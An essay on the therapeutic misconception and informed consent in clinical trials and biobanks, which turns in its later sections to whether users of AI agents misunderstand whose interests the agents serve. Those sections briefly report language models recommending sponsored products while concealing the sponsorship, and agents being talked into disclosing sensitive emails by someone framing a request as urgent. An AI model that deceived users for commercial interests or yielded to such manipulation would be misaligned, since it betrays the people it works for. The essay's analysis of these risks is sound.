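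Appelbaum described one of the interviews in a 2021 lecture, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*. A college-educated woman of 25 had joined a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained without prompting that there were three groups, one of which would get the placebo, and that assignment would be random and double-blind. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, then added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She supposed that each person would probably get the medication they needed. She could define "random" as a lottery, but when she wondered aloud whether this study used one, she concluded that it didn't.

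This woman knew the facts about the study and would probably have done well on a comprehension quiz, but she didn't apply those facts to herself. In *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) use Appelbaum's distinction between perceiving what information means and recognising what it implies for oneself. They note that good communication may correct a failure to do the first without correcting a failure to do the second.

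In 1987 Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues published figures for 88 participants in psychiatric research. Sixty percent did not know that researchers assigned the treatments at random, and 44% did not realise that they might get a placebo. Half believed researchers would adjust their dose to their clinical needs. Some researchers replied that this sort of confusion was to be expected from psychiatric patients, but later studies found it among people with all kinds of illnesses.

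### What a patient gives up by joining a trial

A doctor treating a man for depression chooses a drug that she thinks will suit him. If it doesn't help, she can raise the dose, switch to another drug, or add something to help him sleep. If he joins a trial comparing two drugs, he gives up much of this individualized care. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules that replace it and the reasons for them.

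A computer assigns him to one of the drugs at random. If doctors chose, they might give one drug mostly to sicker patients, and nobody could tell whether the drugs or the patients caused a difference in the results. Neither he nor his doctor knows which drug he is taking, because their expectations could distort the results. The study's written plan, called the protocol, restricts his dose and the other medicines he may take. He may also have to undergo blood tests, scans or biopsies that his own care doesn't require. Christopher and colleagues point out that such rules might be unethical in ordinary care, because they keep doctors from fitting the treatment to the patient.

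Joining a clinical trial can still be a good choice, because trials offer close monitoring and drugs that patients may not be able to get elsewhere. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a US government panel, wrote in 2001 that participants are mistaken only if they think the trial's purpose is to provide treatment, not if they expect good care during it.

### Why the measured rates differ

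Researchers measured the misconception for over two decades without agreeing on what it was. In September 2005, Henderson and colleagues held a workshop in North Carolina to agree on a definition, but they disagreed about a quiz question that asked whether a study's purpose is to help only the patients enrolled in it, only patients in the future, or both. Everyone agreed that "only the patients enrolled" was wrong. Some thought the correct answer was "only patients in the future", because a trial exists to produce knowledge and any benefit to participants is a by-product. Others chose "both", arguing that an experimental drug can also be a reasonable treatment for the person taking it.

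The definition they published in 2007 avoids this dispute. A person has the therapeutic misconception if she does not understand that "the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge", whether or not participants might also benefit. Henderson and colleagues then listed what a participant should grasp about how this purpose affects her:

- the study aims to find out whether a treatment may be useful for future patients;
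- some procedures may serve only the science;
- researchers often know less about the risks and benefits than doctors know about standard treatments;
- a strict protocol typically governs doses, timing and other medicines;
- the clinician treating her is also an investigator.

The definition excludes exaggerated hopes of benefit because a person can expect too much from a drug and still understand that she is in an experiment. Many earlier studies and some later ones included such hopes.

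Satisfaction and confidence are poor evidence that a person has understood what they consented to. Millum and Bromwich cite one of the best-known surveys, published by Steven Joffe and colleagues in 2001, as an example of poor comprehension. Joffe's team sent questionnaires to 287 adults who had recently joined cancer trials at three affiliated institutions in Boston, and 207 replied, typically about two weeks after giving consent. Ninety percent were satisfied with the consent process, and three quarters agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve treatment for future patients. But only 30% rejected the statement that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly (0.25) with how much they knew.

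*Therapeutic misconception in clinical research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) used interviews, which let researchers ask people to explain their answers. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) summarises the results. The interviews covered 225 people in 44 studies, most of them not psychiatric. Of these people, 31% had false beliefs about how far the researchers would tailor treatment to them, 51% had unreasonable beliefs about the benefits given the study's methods, and 62% had at least one of these misconceptions. People who were older, less educated or in worse health were more likely to have one.

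Because interviews are slow, Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues developed a questionnaire in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects* (2012). They recruited 220 people from trials at four US medical centres, interviewed them, and asked them to agree or disagree with 28 statements. They kept the ten statements that worked best, which cover three beliefs: that the study fits treatment to each individual, that a researcher's most important task is to help the participants, and that the study's purpose is to give each participant the best treatment available. In the interviews, 50.5% of participants showed some evidence of the therapeutic misconception. According to Psychiatric News, 24.5% had a mistaken belief about individual treatment, 35% about benefit, and 15% about purpose.

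The same interviews give a rate of 15% or 50.5%, depending on which mistakes count. The 15% is probably closer to what Henderson and colleagues meant, though their list also covers some of the beliefs about individual treatment. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who says that "half of participants" have the misconception is using the broad definition.

How researchers treat "unsure" answers matters nearly as much. In Joffe's survey, 29% of patients agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best, and another 40% were unsure. About 70% therefore failed to recognise that the treatment was unproven, but fewer than half of them held a false belief. Wording can also mislead people. Patients were asked whether they agreed that all the treatments in "my clinical trial" were standard. Those assigned to the standard treatment agreed more often than the others, probably because they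 were thinking of their own group. Their answer was true of the treatment they were getting, but it was scored as a mistake.

Doctors didn't always give the expected answers either. Joffe's team sent the same questions to the clinicians who had obtained consent, and only 28 of the 61 who replied agreed that trials mainly aim to help future patients. In a later survey cited by Henderson and colleagues, 20% of oncologists thought the main social purpose of research was to give participants state-of-the-art therapy. Either many doctors share the misconception, or the question is less clear-cut than its designers believed. The dispute at the 2005 workshop suggests that the second explanation is partly right.

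The ten-statement questionnaire also can't reliably identify which individuals have the misconception. At the cut-off that Appelbaum and colleagues chose, it flagged 72% of the people whom interviewers judged to have it and 39% of those they judged not to. About a third of the people it flagged were false alarms. The questionnaire is useful for comparing groups, but a researcher who used it to decide whom to exclude from a trial would turn away many people who understood well enough.

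### Bad odds and high hopes

In *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, Horng and Grady proposed separating the therapeutic misconception from therapeutic misestimation and therapeutic optimism, which resemble it. Misestimation means greatly overestimating the chance of benefit or underestimating the risk, while optimism means hoping for a good result.

Phase I cancer trials, which mainly test whether a new drug is safe and at what dose, illustrate the difference between misconception, misestimation and hope. Heynemann and colleagues cite three reviews of such trials in a US government programme. Scans showed a favourable response in 4.2% of patients between 1974 and 1982, 10.6% between 1991 and 2002, and 12.2% between 2000 and 2019. Deaths from the drugs' toxicity stayed well under 1%. A patient who thinks the trial's doctors will set her dose by what is best for her has the misconception.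 If she knows the trial is testing doses but thinks her tumour has an even chance of shrinking, she has misestimated. If she knows the odds are about one in eight and says "I believe it will work for me", she may only be expressing hope.

According to Heynemann and colleagues, Horng and Grady consider the misconception always ethically troubling because the person is wrong about what kind of activity she has joined. How much a misestimate matters depends on its size and on the person. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips, when a standard treatment without that side effect is available. The same error would matter less for most people.

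The violinist's case also gives reason to doubt that the misconception is always worse than a mistake about a number. Her mistake could end her career, whereas a patient who mistakes a trial of two well-tested blood pressure drugs for ordinary care may lose very little. Others place these mistakes on a continuum, and distinguish a generally hopeful character from "unrealistic optimism", a bias about one event that can distort a decision. An interviewer can tell a hopeful patient from a mistaken one only by asking follow-up questions, since both may tick the same box.

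### Correcting the misconception

Lidz, Albert and colleagues (2015), in *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?*, argue that the misconception mostly doesn't come from missing information that a fuller consent form could supply. Researchers think of a trial as a way to find out whether a treatment works, while most participants think about their own illness and what might be done for it, and fit whatever they hear into that frame. On this account, the woman in the 1980s interview heard "random" as a fact about the study and kept assuming that her treatment would depend on what she needed.

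Some research practices make the personal frame more natural. Appelbaum noted in his lecture that researchers give trials names such as BEST, MAGIC and PROVED and are reluctant to use the word "experiment", though he thought deliberate deception was rare. According to *Therapeutic misconceptions*, an article for teams who care for patients around surgery, the misconception is more likely when the person asking for consent is both the patient's doctor and a study investigator.

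Christopher and colleagues tested whether they could change the frame. They recruited patients being treated for heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and asked each to consider an imaginary trial for their own illness, modelled on real trials. A computer randomly assigned the patients to two groups, and 154 completed the study. The 80 in the control group watched narrated slides that resembled an ordinary consent discussion. The other 74 watched a 12-minute presentation on why trials work as they do, which Christopher and colleagues call "scientific reframing", and then the same slides.

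The presentation explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better. It gave the reasons for assigning treatments at random, limiting doses and other medicines, and keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. It ended by explaining that all of this protects the validity of the results and does nothing to improve the participants' care.

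Both groups then answered the ten-statement questionnaire, which is scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores indicating more misconception. The control group averaged 30.9 and the reframing group 24.9. (The abstract gives 26.4 for the reframing group, but the six-point difference reported in the results matches 24.9.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 2 to 10 points. Six points is equivalent to changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right. People with less education started with more misconception, and Christopher and colleagues saw a reduction at every level of education.

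Researchers had worried that people who understood trials properly would stop joining them. When Christopher and colleagues asked participants whether they would enrol, 56.3% of the control group and 52.4% of the reframing group said yes. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small, and by a rough calculation from these percentages, the results are compatible with anything from a real drop of about twenty percentage points to a small rise. More suggestively, those who would have joined had almost the same average misconception score (27.9) as those who would have refused (27.8).

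This is good evidence that a short explanation can change how people answer, but weaker evidence that it would change what they believe when they are ill and someone offers them a place in a trial. Nobody in the study was going to receive a drug. Participants answered right after the presentation, which had covered much of what the questionnaire asks about, and the control group had no other 12-minute activity in its place. Even under these favourable conditions, the explanation reduced the misconception but did not eliminate it, since the reframing group's average was still well above the minimum of 10.

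### Does the misconception make consent invalid?

Christopher and colleagues argue that a person who misunderstands a trial's purpose or methods is deciding on inadequate information, and that researchers who ignore this show too little respect for her autonomy and dignity. Henderson and colleagues add that the misconception can wrong people who are not physically harmed, or who even benefit, if they lacked information essential to their decision. On the standard view of consent, people must understand whatever researchers are required to disclose, so consent based on this misconception is invalid.

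Millum and Bromwich disagree. On their minimal view, a participant has to know which procedures she is permitting but not their purpose. A patient who wrongly thinks a drug has been proven the best still knows she is letting the doctors give it to her, so her consent may well be valid.

Their argument works better for some versions of the misconception than for others. A mistake about purpose doesn't change what is done to the participant, since a blood test involves the same needle whether it serves the patient or science. But a man who believes that his doctor will adjust his dose if he gets worse is wrong about what will happen to him. He might say that he agreed to adjustable treatment and didn't get it. Millum and Bromwich could reply that he did agree to take the tablets, and that researchers must disclose the fixed dosing but he doesn't have to understand it. That reply seems inadequate,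 at least when the dose is what he cares about most. In the 1987 study, half of the participants believed that their dose would be adjusted in this way.

Dougherty's principle is that people can't rely on consent they know to result from serious ignorance. It applies more strongly to researchers now than it did in 1982, because they have had decades to learn about the misconception. If the 12-minute presentation works in real trials, researchers who don't use it or something like it will find it harder to claim that they gave participants a fair chance to understand.

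Christopher and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, however. Under Millum and Bromwich's account, withholding information from someone invalidates her consent only if the information would have changed her decision. If people are about as willing to join a trial after their misconception is corrected as before, the misconception may seldom determine their decision. But that inference relies on hypothetical trials and an imprecise estimate. Appelbaum reports that real participants can react strongly when they discover that chance decided their treatment, or that their doctor didn't know what they were taking. Some have sued, claiming that researchers deceived them.

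The misconception probably invalidates consent when the mistake concerns something serious, the researchers know or should know that the participant is relying on it, and she would have refused if she had understood. A participant who has the general idea that doctors will look after her, and who loses little by being wrong, has still given valid consent.

A belief that was once a misconception can also become accurate as trials change. Heynemann and colleagues describe cancer trials that match drugs to the biology of a patient's tumour, and others that adjust doses during the study based on the results so far. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, states that the best management of any cancer patient is in a trial. A patient who believes she will get individual attention may be right about one trial and wrong about the next, so researchers need to know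 how a trial works before they can tell whether she has misunderstood it.

### Do users have a similar misconception about AI agents?

The user who asked for a trip to Lisbon might suppose that the agent considered only her dates, budget and tastes when it picked her hotel, but several companies may have influenced the choice before she typed anything. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) distinguishes the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, and the developer that builds the agent around it. Besides any commission the provider takes, training could make the model tend to favour large hotel chains, and the developer could set a default, such as which booking site to search first. The user sees none of this, though the hotel may still suit her well.

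Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that commercial influence can work this way. In a 2026 study, Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models on product recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They even promoted payday loans when standing instructions hidden from the user required it. The models rarely needed to make false statements, because omissions and slanted descriptions were enough. These results show what a developer could make an agent do, but not how many developers do it.

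A counterpart to the therapeutic misconception would be the belief that only the user's wishes and interests shaped the agent's choices. It is less clear that users believe this. Cheong and colleagues write that users expect an agent to put their interests first, protect their private information and report truthfully on its work. They use these expectations as the starting point for a legal argument (American law demands undivided loyalty from a human agent) and do not measure them. The most important part of the parallel is therefore untested.

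We can't use rates from clinical trials to estimate how often users believe an agent is acting only for them, because the trial participants were answering questions about doctors and drugs. Users might have this belief more often than patients do. An agent answers in the first person, refers to the user's own calendar, and explains its choice in terms of her request, all of which encourage the belief. Nobody explains to her that the system has other purposes, as a trial's staff would. On the other hand, many people have spent years seeing sponsored search results, and may trust a booking agent much less than a sick person trusts a hospital. Some may even be too suspicious, and assume the agent chose a hotel for the commission when it was simply the cheapest.

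The comparison also fails in some respects. A trial deliberately assigns treatment by lottery rather than by the patient's needs. An agent's choices do depend on what the user asked for, although other influences also affect them. So the belief that "the agent chose this for me" is partly true in a way that "the researchers chose this drug for me" is not. Commercial agents also lack anything like the defining purpose that Henderson and colleagues found in research. A provider's aims of serving users and making money are both real. Calling it a misconception to think that the agent is there to help would repeat the mistake of insisting that a trial can have only one aim.

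Measuring the belief would also be difficult. In a trial, an interviewer can check a participant's answer against the protocol, which describes how patients get their treatments. With an agent, there may be no such document. The developer knows its own contracts and the instructions it gave the agent, but may not know how training affected the agent's choice between two similar hotels. Researchers could get around this by building a test agent with a known commercial default, letting people use it for a real booking, and then asking them why it chose as it did.

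The 1980s interview suggests asking users about their own case, because general questions about how AI agents work would miss this kind of misunderstanding. A user may agree that companies sometimes pay for placement, and even recall reading that this provider takes commissions. The interviewer would still need to ask why the agent chose this hotel for her. If she answers that it must have been the best one for her needs, she has made the same kind of mistake as the woman who could define "random" and still expected the medication she needed.

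The same interviews would need to separate this belief from a misjudgment of risk. Cheong and colleagues describe a test in which agents disclosed 124 emails, which included Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. A user who knows that strangers can manipulate an agent but thinks it almost never happens may be misjudging the risk, but she isn't confused about whose interests the agent serves. A user who says "I'm sure it will find me something nice" may be making neither mistake.

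Mental-health chatbots would be an especially good place to look for a similar misunderstanding, because their users may actually be seeking therapy. Someone in distress might take a chatbot's replies as the judgment of a carer concerned only with her recovery, when the provider has also shaped those replies to limit its liability or keep people using the product. This would resemble the therapeutic misconception but not be an instance of it, since no research is involved. But if the provider randomly assigned users to two versions of the chatbot to learn which relieves depression better, the original definition would apply. A user who thought the provider had chosen her version to suit her would have the same misconception as the patients in 1982.

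If users do hold this belief, its effect on their consent would depend on what it concerns. A user who doesn't realise that training gave the agent a mild preference for hotel chains has still validly authorized it to book her a hotel. A commission is more serious, and experience with trials suggests that telling her about it may not be enough. She could read that the provider earns commissions from some hotels, understand the sentence, and never connect it with the hotel in her confirmation email. Under Christopher and colleagues' approach, the provider would explain, before she links her card, how it makes money and how that can affect what the agent picks. The provider could also label the booking itself, which has the advantage over a general explanation of being about her own hotel.

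## Can people consent to actions nobody can yet describe?

A provider that takes commissions from hotels knows this and can tell the user. But when she linked her inbox in March, nobody could have told her that the agent would email her colleague in May. By May the provider may also have replaced the model that runs the agent with one that can do things its staff hadn't seen in March. Clearer forms and longer explanations don't help here, because nobody has the missing information yet.

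### When nobody knows what the agent will become

People often have to accept a provider's terms before they use an AI service, and some AI systems can change how they work afterwards. Someone who accepts the terms today can't know what she is agreeing to for next year. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this problem "radical ignorance" and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible.

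Steinberg thinks consent can be valid without being fully informed. People face radical ignorance in settings other than AI, and in some of them they still seem able to consent. The proposed explanation is that some institutions protect people's autonomy well enough to make their consent valid. If that is right, similar protections could make consent to AI valid too.

Medicine suggests what these protections might look like. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) points out that the law lets people agree to organ donation and high-risk surgery without knowing how these will change their lives. The law requires only that the doctor disclose the important clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, and that the patient choose voluntarily. Sakr, who is writing about abortion, wants institutions to support such decisions with accurate information, counselling that doesn't push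 the patient either way, and protection from coercion. These measures help the patient while she is deciding. An agent's user may decide in a minute and the agent may then act for months, so the user also needs protection after the decision.

What would help her also depends on why she is ignorant. If the provider installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool, such as the ability to make phone calls, it can tell her at the time. If the agent changes gradually by itself, for instance through notes it keeps on her habits, there may be no specific time to tell her. Some of her ignorance doesn't come from changes to the agent. The agent that emailed her colleague may have been the same system she connected in March, responding to an invitation and a calendar that nobody had foreseen.

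### Does this ignorance defeat consent?

Daniel Villiger argues that people can validly consent even when only experience could remove their ignorance. As Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) note in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, he focuses especially on "transformative" treatments, whose consequences patients can't fully anticipate. The philosopher Laurie Paul developed this idea in 2014. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and some also change what people care about. Having a child often does both. A woman who agrees to carry a child for another couple can't know beforehand how she will feel about handing over the baby. Susan Dodds and Karen Jones argued in 1989 that she therefore can't give fully informed consent.

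Villiger replies that her doctor has withheld nothing, since nobody has the information. If her consent is invalid, it must be because she doesn't understand enough. But people can sometimes imagine an unfamiliar experience fairly well. People with body integrity identity disorder, who feel that a limb isn't theirs, often rehearse life without it by tying up a leg and using crutches. In a study of 21 who had an amputation, participants were very happy with their bodies afterwards. Villiger treats this as a sign that they had understood what they were choosing. He is generally cautious about using satisfaction and regret as evidence, though, because a treatment might change people so much that they come to value a result they would have refused had they foreseen it.

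His main argument starts from the purpose of understanding, which is to let a patient weigh the reasons for and against each option. Doctors usually know more about the options, so she relies on what her doctor tells her. When nobody knows how a treatment will turn out for her, the doctor knows no more about that than she does. But the doctor can still tell her that part of the outcome is unknowable, and she can understand this and decide to take the risk. A rule against accepting such risks would take the decision away from her in the name of protecting her autonomy.

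Villiger also argues that doctors can't have a duty to tell patients what nobody knows. This excuses the doctor, but it doesn't show that the patient's consent is valid. Dougherty's medic had done all she could to inform the trapped refugee, and his thumbs-up still seemed too uninformed to count. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that the refugee, unlike Villiger's patient, didn't know there was a risk he was missing. Keren and Lev draw this distinction in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent only reads her mail is in error, but someone who knows that she can't tell what it will do with her mail, and holds no false belief about it, is merely ignorant. If the difference matters as much as Keren and Lev think, providers should worry more about users' false beliefs than about what users can't predict.

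Villiger argues that a patient can reasonably choose something unknown once she has learned what she can about it. This is partly a reply to a position in the debate over psychedelic therapy, which changes some patients' priorities. In one trial for people who wanted to stop smoking, some participants came to see quitting as secondary. On the position Villiger disputes, patients can authorize such treatment, much as a gambler can pay 20 dollars to roll a die without knowing how many sides it has or what the prize is. But a doctor also has a duty to help a patient choose what fits her values, and can't do that if the treatment may change those values. On this view, the patient's permission is real but isn't informed consent as medicine understands it, so something else must help to justify the treatment.

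The two sides are closer than they sound, since both let the patient consent and both want the doctor to be open about what nobody knows. They disagree about whether that is enough when the person asking for consent also has a professional duty of care. It is probably enough for an agent arranging a weekend in Lisbon. An agent that manages someone's pension has a role more like the doctor's, so the appeal to a duty of care is stronger in that case.

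Even if Villiger is right about medicine, his argument covers only part of the problem with agents. His patient knows what the surgeon will do but not what life will be like afterwards. When a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon, she has a good idea of what the weekend will be like, but she doesn't know what the agent will do to arrange it. Millum and Bromwich, who ask for less understanding than almost anyone, still require people to know what they are permitting. The user therefore needs a way to permit a range of actions that is definite enough to exclude some, even though nobody can list what it includes.

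### One permission for many studies

Biobanks have faced this difficulty since the 1990s. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains that a biobank collects samples before anyone has thought of most of the research, may keep them for decades, and may use them in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Asking every participant about every study would take money away from research and could bias the results, since people who didn't reply might differ from those who did. Participants might also tire of the requests and start agreeing out of habit.

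Many biobanks have therefore adopted broad consent, a single permission for a range of future studies. A full version has five parts:

- **Bounded purposes.** The biobank says what the research will be for, such as understanding dementia, and what it rules out.
- **Named kinds of user.** It says what sorts of researchers and institutions may have the samples, though not which individuals.
- **Review of each new use.** An ethics committee approves every study and checks that it falls within the consent.
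- **Continuing information.** Participants hear about the research as it develops.
- **Withdrawal.** They can leave at any time.

Biobanks often neglect the fourth part. Mikkelsen and colleagues write that participants normally hear little or nothing after they enrol. This weakens the fifth part as well, because people who have forgotten they are in a biobank won't think of leaving it.

Blanket consent, by contrast, permits any use by anyone. In *The ethics of biobanking*, Neil Manson rejects the view, sometimes held by critics, that broad consent is a euphemism for blanket consent. He argues that all consent is to types of action. Someone who joins an ordinary trial agrees to let its staff do certain kinds of things, and if one researcher replaces another, nobody thinks the hospital must ask the participant again. Broad consent covers wider types of action, but it still restricts what people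 may do and who may do it. Manson wonders whether people would have reacted differently if its inventors had called it "restricted consent".

The logical point is sound, but it doesn't establish how broad a type can be before it stops restricting anything. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, find no common standard for where broad consent ends and unrestricted consent begins. Consent to "health-related research" excludes weapons development but allows most of what a biobank might do. Permission for an agent to "help with everyday tasks" would exclude even less.

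### What the law requires

US and European law both allow broad consent for research but try to stop it from becoming blanket consent. The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally supported research on people, has allowed broad consent since 2018 for later studies with samples and data that researchers can trace to a person. The request must describe the types of research clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the later studies. It must also say what samples or information researchers may use, whether they may share them, what types of institutions or researchers may do the work, and for how long, which may be indefinitely. Unless participants will receive details of each study, the request must warn them that they won't, and that they might have refused some of the studies if asked.

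That last warning is unusual and rather good because it tells people plainly that they are agreeing to some things they might dislike. In Keren and Lev's terms, it turns a possible error into acknowledged ignorance. Providers of AI agents could copy it almost word for word, warning users that the agent will take some steps without asking them and that they might have said no to some of those steps.

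However, the US rule has a large gap. Researchers who remove the details that identify a person can use her sample without telling her or getting even broad consent, so many have little reason to ask.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific. Recital 33, an explanatory passage in the regulation, relaxes this for science. It says that researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data, so people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research keeps to recognised ethical standards. People should also be able to consent to only some areas, or parts of a project. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, has said that researchers can't use the recital to justify processing health data for just any future purpose.

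According to Wiertz and Boldt, scholars still dispute whether broad consent as biobanks practise it meets the GDPR's standard. The regulation also lets researchers proceed without consent on other grounds, such as showing a public interest. In any case, recital 33's allowance covers only scientific research, so a company selling a booking agent couldn't rely on it.

### The case for asking once

Supporters of broad consent often say that research on this scale would be impossible without it. Mikkelsen and colleagues make the more interesting claim that it can protect participants better than asking for consent to each study. Once a nurse has drawn the blood, the physical risk is almost over. The main remaining danger is that someone will leak or steal personal information. That risk depends mostly on the biobank's security and data-sharing rules, which are the same for every study, so the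 biobank can explain them at the start. A form about one particular study would draw participants' attention to the study's topic and away from these protections.

A biobank that asks for consent only once can also afford to do it face to face, while one that asks a hundred times a year will use email or a website. Mikkelsen and colleagues cite some evidence that people understand more when they talk to someone in person.

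Part of this carries over to agents. A stranger's email could contain instructions for the agent whether the user is booking a flight or sorting newsletters, and the danger depends largely on how the provider built the system. The user could learn about this risk once, before linking her inbox, and wouldn't need a reminder with every task. But she risks losing money on a non-refundable fare only when the agent books one. With agents, much of the risk comes from the particular action, so a single conversation at the start can cover less of it.

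Another objection to broad consent is that it takes away control that people have a right to. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian legal scholar, holds that participants have a continuing right to control their samples and health information. Manson agrees that they have this right but denies that broad consent violates it. He compares it to the right of a camera's owner, who can lend her camera to one friend for one afternoon, on condition that he doesn't use it in the rain. Her choices determine what he may do with it, but she can't order him to take photographs. Participants have the same kind of control over their blood. They can decide who may use it and for what, but they can't direct the research.

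Manson concludes that these rights don't oblige biobanks to offer the continuing control that Caulfield wants. One reason may be that a biobank can refuse a participant's terms, just as a friend can decline to borrow the camera if its owner insists on approving every photograph. If a participant insists on hearing about every study and the biobank can't afford to ask her each time, it can turn her away without violating her rights, as long as it doesn't use her blood.

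This defence fits agents less well. An agent is supposed to work for its user, whereas a biobank works for science and its participants have no authority over it. The user is more like an employer, and Manson contrasts an employer's power to give orders with an owner's power to give permission. If she tells the agent not to contact anyone at her office, she is giving it an order, not just attaching a condition to her permission. A provider that gave her no way to do this would be selling her an assistant she couldn't direct.

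### What low risk can hide

In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with very high rates of diabetes. Many donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form described it much more broadly, as a study of the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, which contradicted the Havasupai's account that they originated in the canyon. Members of the tribe learned of these studies in 2003 and later sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining blood.

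These studies reused existing samples, so a reviewer looking for physical danger would have found nothing wrong. The harm was that people had unknowingly contributed to research that stigmatised them or contradicted their beliefs. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that such violations of participants' values are a main hazard of biobanks, and that they become more likely the longer a biobank keeps its samples, because research methods and people's values both change.

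The Havasupai case poses a difficulty for broad consent because the schizophrenia research arguably fell within the words of the consent form, so a committee that compared the study with the form might have approved it. A proper check should have stopped the migration research, since migration isn't a disorder. The case shows that a limit on purposes protects people only if they and the researchers understand it the same way. It doesn't show that broad consent fails when a biobank includes all five parts, because the Havasupai didn't have the protections of a well-run biobank.

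Ordinary broad consent doesn't solve this problem, as Mikkelsen and colleagues admit. They argue that any model of consent in biobanks should inform people about the relevant risks, let them judge whether the research agrees with their values, and protect them for as long as they take part. They think broad consent does well on the first criterion but badly on the other two, so they propose a "deep" version. The consent would state the core values that guide which studies the biobank accepts. Reviewers would have to judge, as a separate step, whether each new study falls within what participants agreed to, and to consider minorities who might object to a study that most people find harmless. Participants would keep receiving information so that their right to leave remained meaningful.

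Wiertz and Boldt think the argument from risk is incomplete because a person may care which research she supports even if a study is perfectly safe, and deciding this is part of governing her own life. They also cite the bioethicist Thomas Ploug, who warns that patients uneasy about what happens to their data may start withholding information from their doctors. Deep consent partly addresses the first point, since people can choose a biobank whose stated values they share. But a committee applying those values still has to guess what each participant would have said.

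An agent can also violate a user's values without losing her any money. Suppose an observant Jew asks an agent to arrange a trip to a wedding for under 900 euros, and it books a Saturday flight because that costs 40 euros less. The flight gets her there within budget, and anyone checking for financial harm would see no problem. But she might mind it more than losing the whole fare. Her instructions didn't rule out Saturday travel, and it may never have occurred to her that they needed to.

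### Consent that covers things that don't exist yet

A further objection is that people's circumstances change after they consent. A healthy 25-year-old might give blood to a biobank and let researchers see her present and future medical records. They contain a broken wrist and some vaccinations, so she sees little to worry about. Ten years later, they include depression, an addiction and a violent partner. She might well refuse if someone asked her now, but nobody does, and she may no longer remember signing. She has the right to withdraw at any time, but in the Swedish biobank mentioned earlier, only about a third of participants knew that they could.

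The law does little to prevent this. US health privacy rules require an authorization to have an expiry date, but allow it to say "none" when the purpose is research. UK Biobank, one of the largest biobanks in the world, asks participants for indefinite access to their health records, including after they lose mental capacity or die. It reduces the danger by collecting only coded entries about health conditions, not letters or notes of what patients told their doctors. A new European regulation on health data limits researchers' permits to ten years, which can be extended by another ten.

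Some health lawyers would go further and end access to new records after a fixed period, such as five years, unless participants renew their consent. Researchers can object that they would lose touch with some people and that others would refuse, making it harder to follow diseases over time. That loss seems tolerable, since they could keep using the samples and records they already have. The possibility of refusal is also a weak objection, because it is the best reason to ask people.

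An inbox keeps growing, as a medical record does. When the user linked hers in March, it held newsletters and receipts. By the autumn it might hold a diagnosis or letters from a divorce lawyer, and the March permission would still be in force. Agent providers have less reason than biobanks to keep permanent access, because an agent's tasks end. Research into dementia may need decades of records, but booking a trip to Lisbon requires the inbox only for an afternoon. A provider could end the access when the booking is complete and ask again next time.

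### The trip to Lisbon under broad consent

If the provider had asked for the user's permission the way a careful biobank would, it would have started by limiting the purpose. "Arranging a trip" is already a narrower purpose than most biobanks offer. It excludes buying her a sofa or reading her medical letters for reasons unrelated to the trip.

But a purpose restricts a biobank more than it restricts an agent. Researchers can do only so many things with a tube of blood and a set of records, so a participant who knows what the research is for has a fair idea of what they might do. An agent with an inbox, a browser and a payment card can pursue a simple purpose in many ways, including emailing the user's colleague or opening an airline credit card to bring the fare under budget. Broad consent for agents would therefore have to limit the means as well as the purpose. The provider could say,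 for example, that the agent may search, fill in forms and pay for travel, but may not write to people the user knows or open accounts in her name. Deciding how finely to divide these permissions raises problems that biobanks also faced when they tried letting participants choose among categories of use.

Like a biobank, the provider could easily name the kinds of user. It could tell her that only airlines, hotels and booking sites will receive her name and passport details. It would also have to say whether other companies' agents may do part of the work, and under whose rules. Biobanks make researchers sign agreements before they receive samples, and a provider could make similar agreements with the companies that supply parts of its agent, but doing so with every hotel in Lisbon would be impractical. Once a hotel has her details, what happens to them depends on the hotel's own practices.

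The review of each new use is much harder to copy. An ethics committee meets on a schedule, reads a plan and may take weeks to reply. A programming agent's typical stretch of work lasts under a minute, so a committee couldn't approve each step in time. Software could check the agent's actions against the permission quickly enough, but the check isn't independent if the provider designs and runs it. The software might also miss the objections of people who differ from the majority, which Mikkelsen and colleagues want reviewers to look for.

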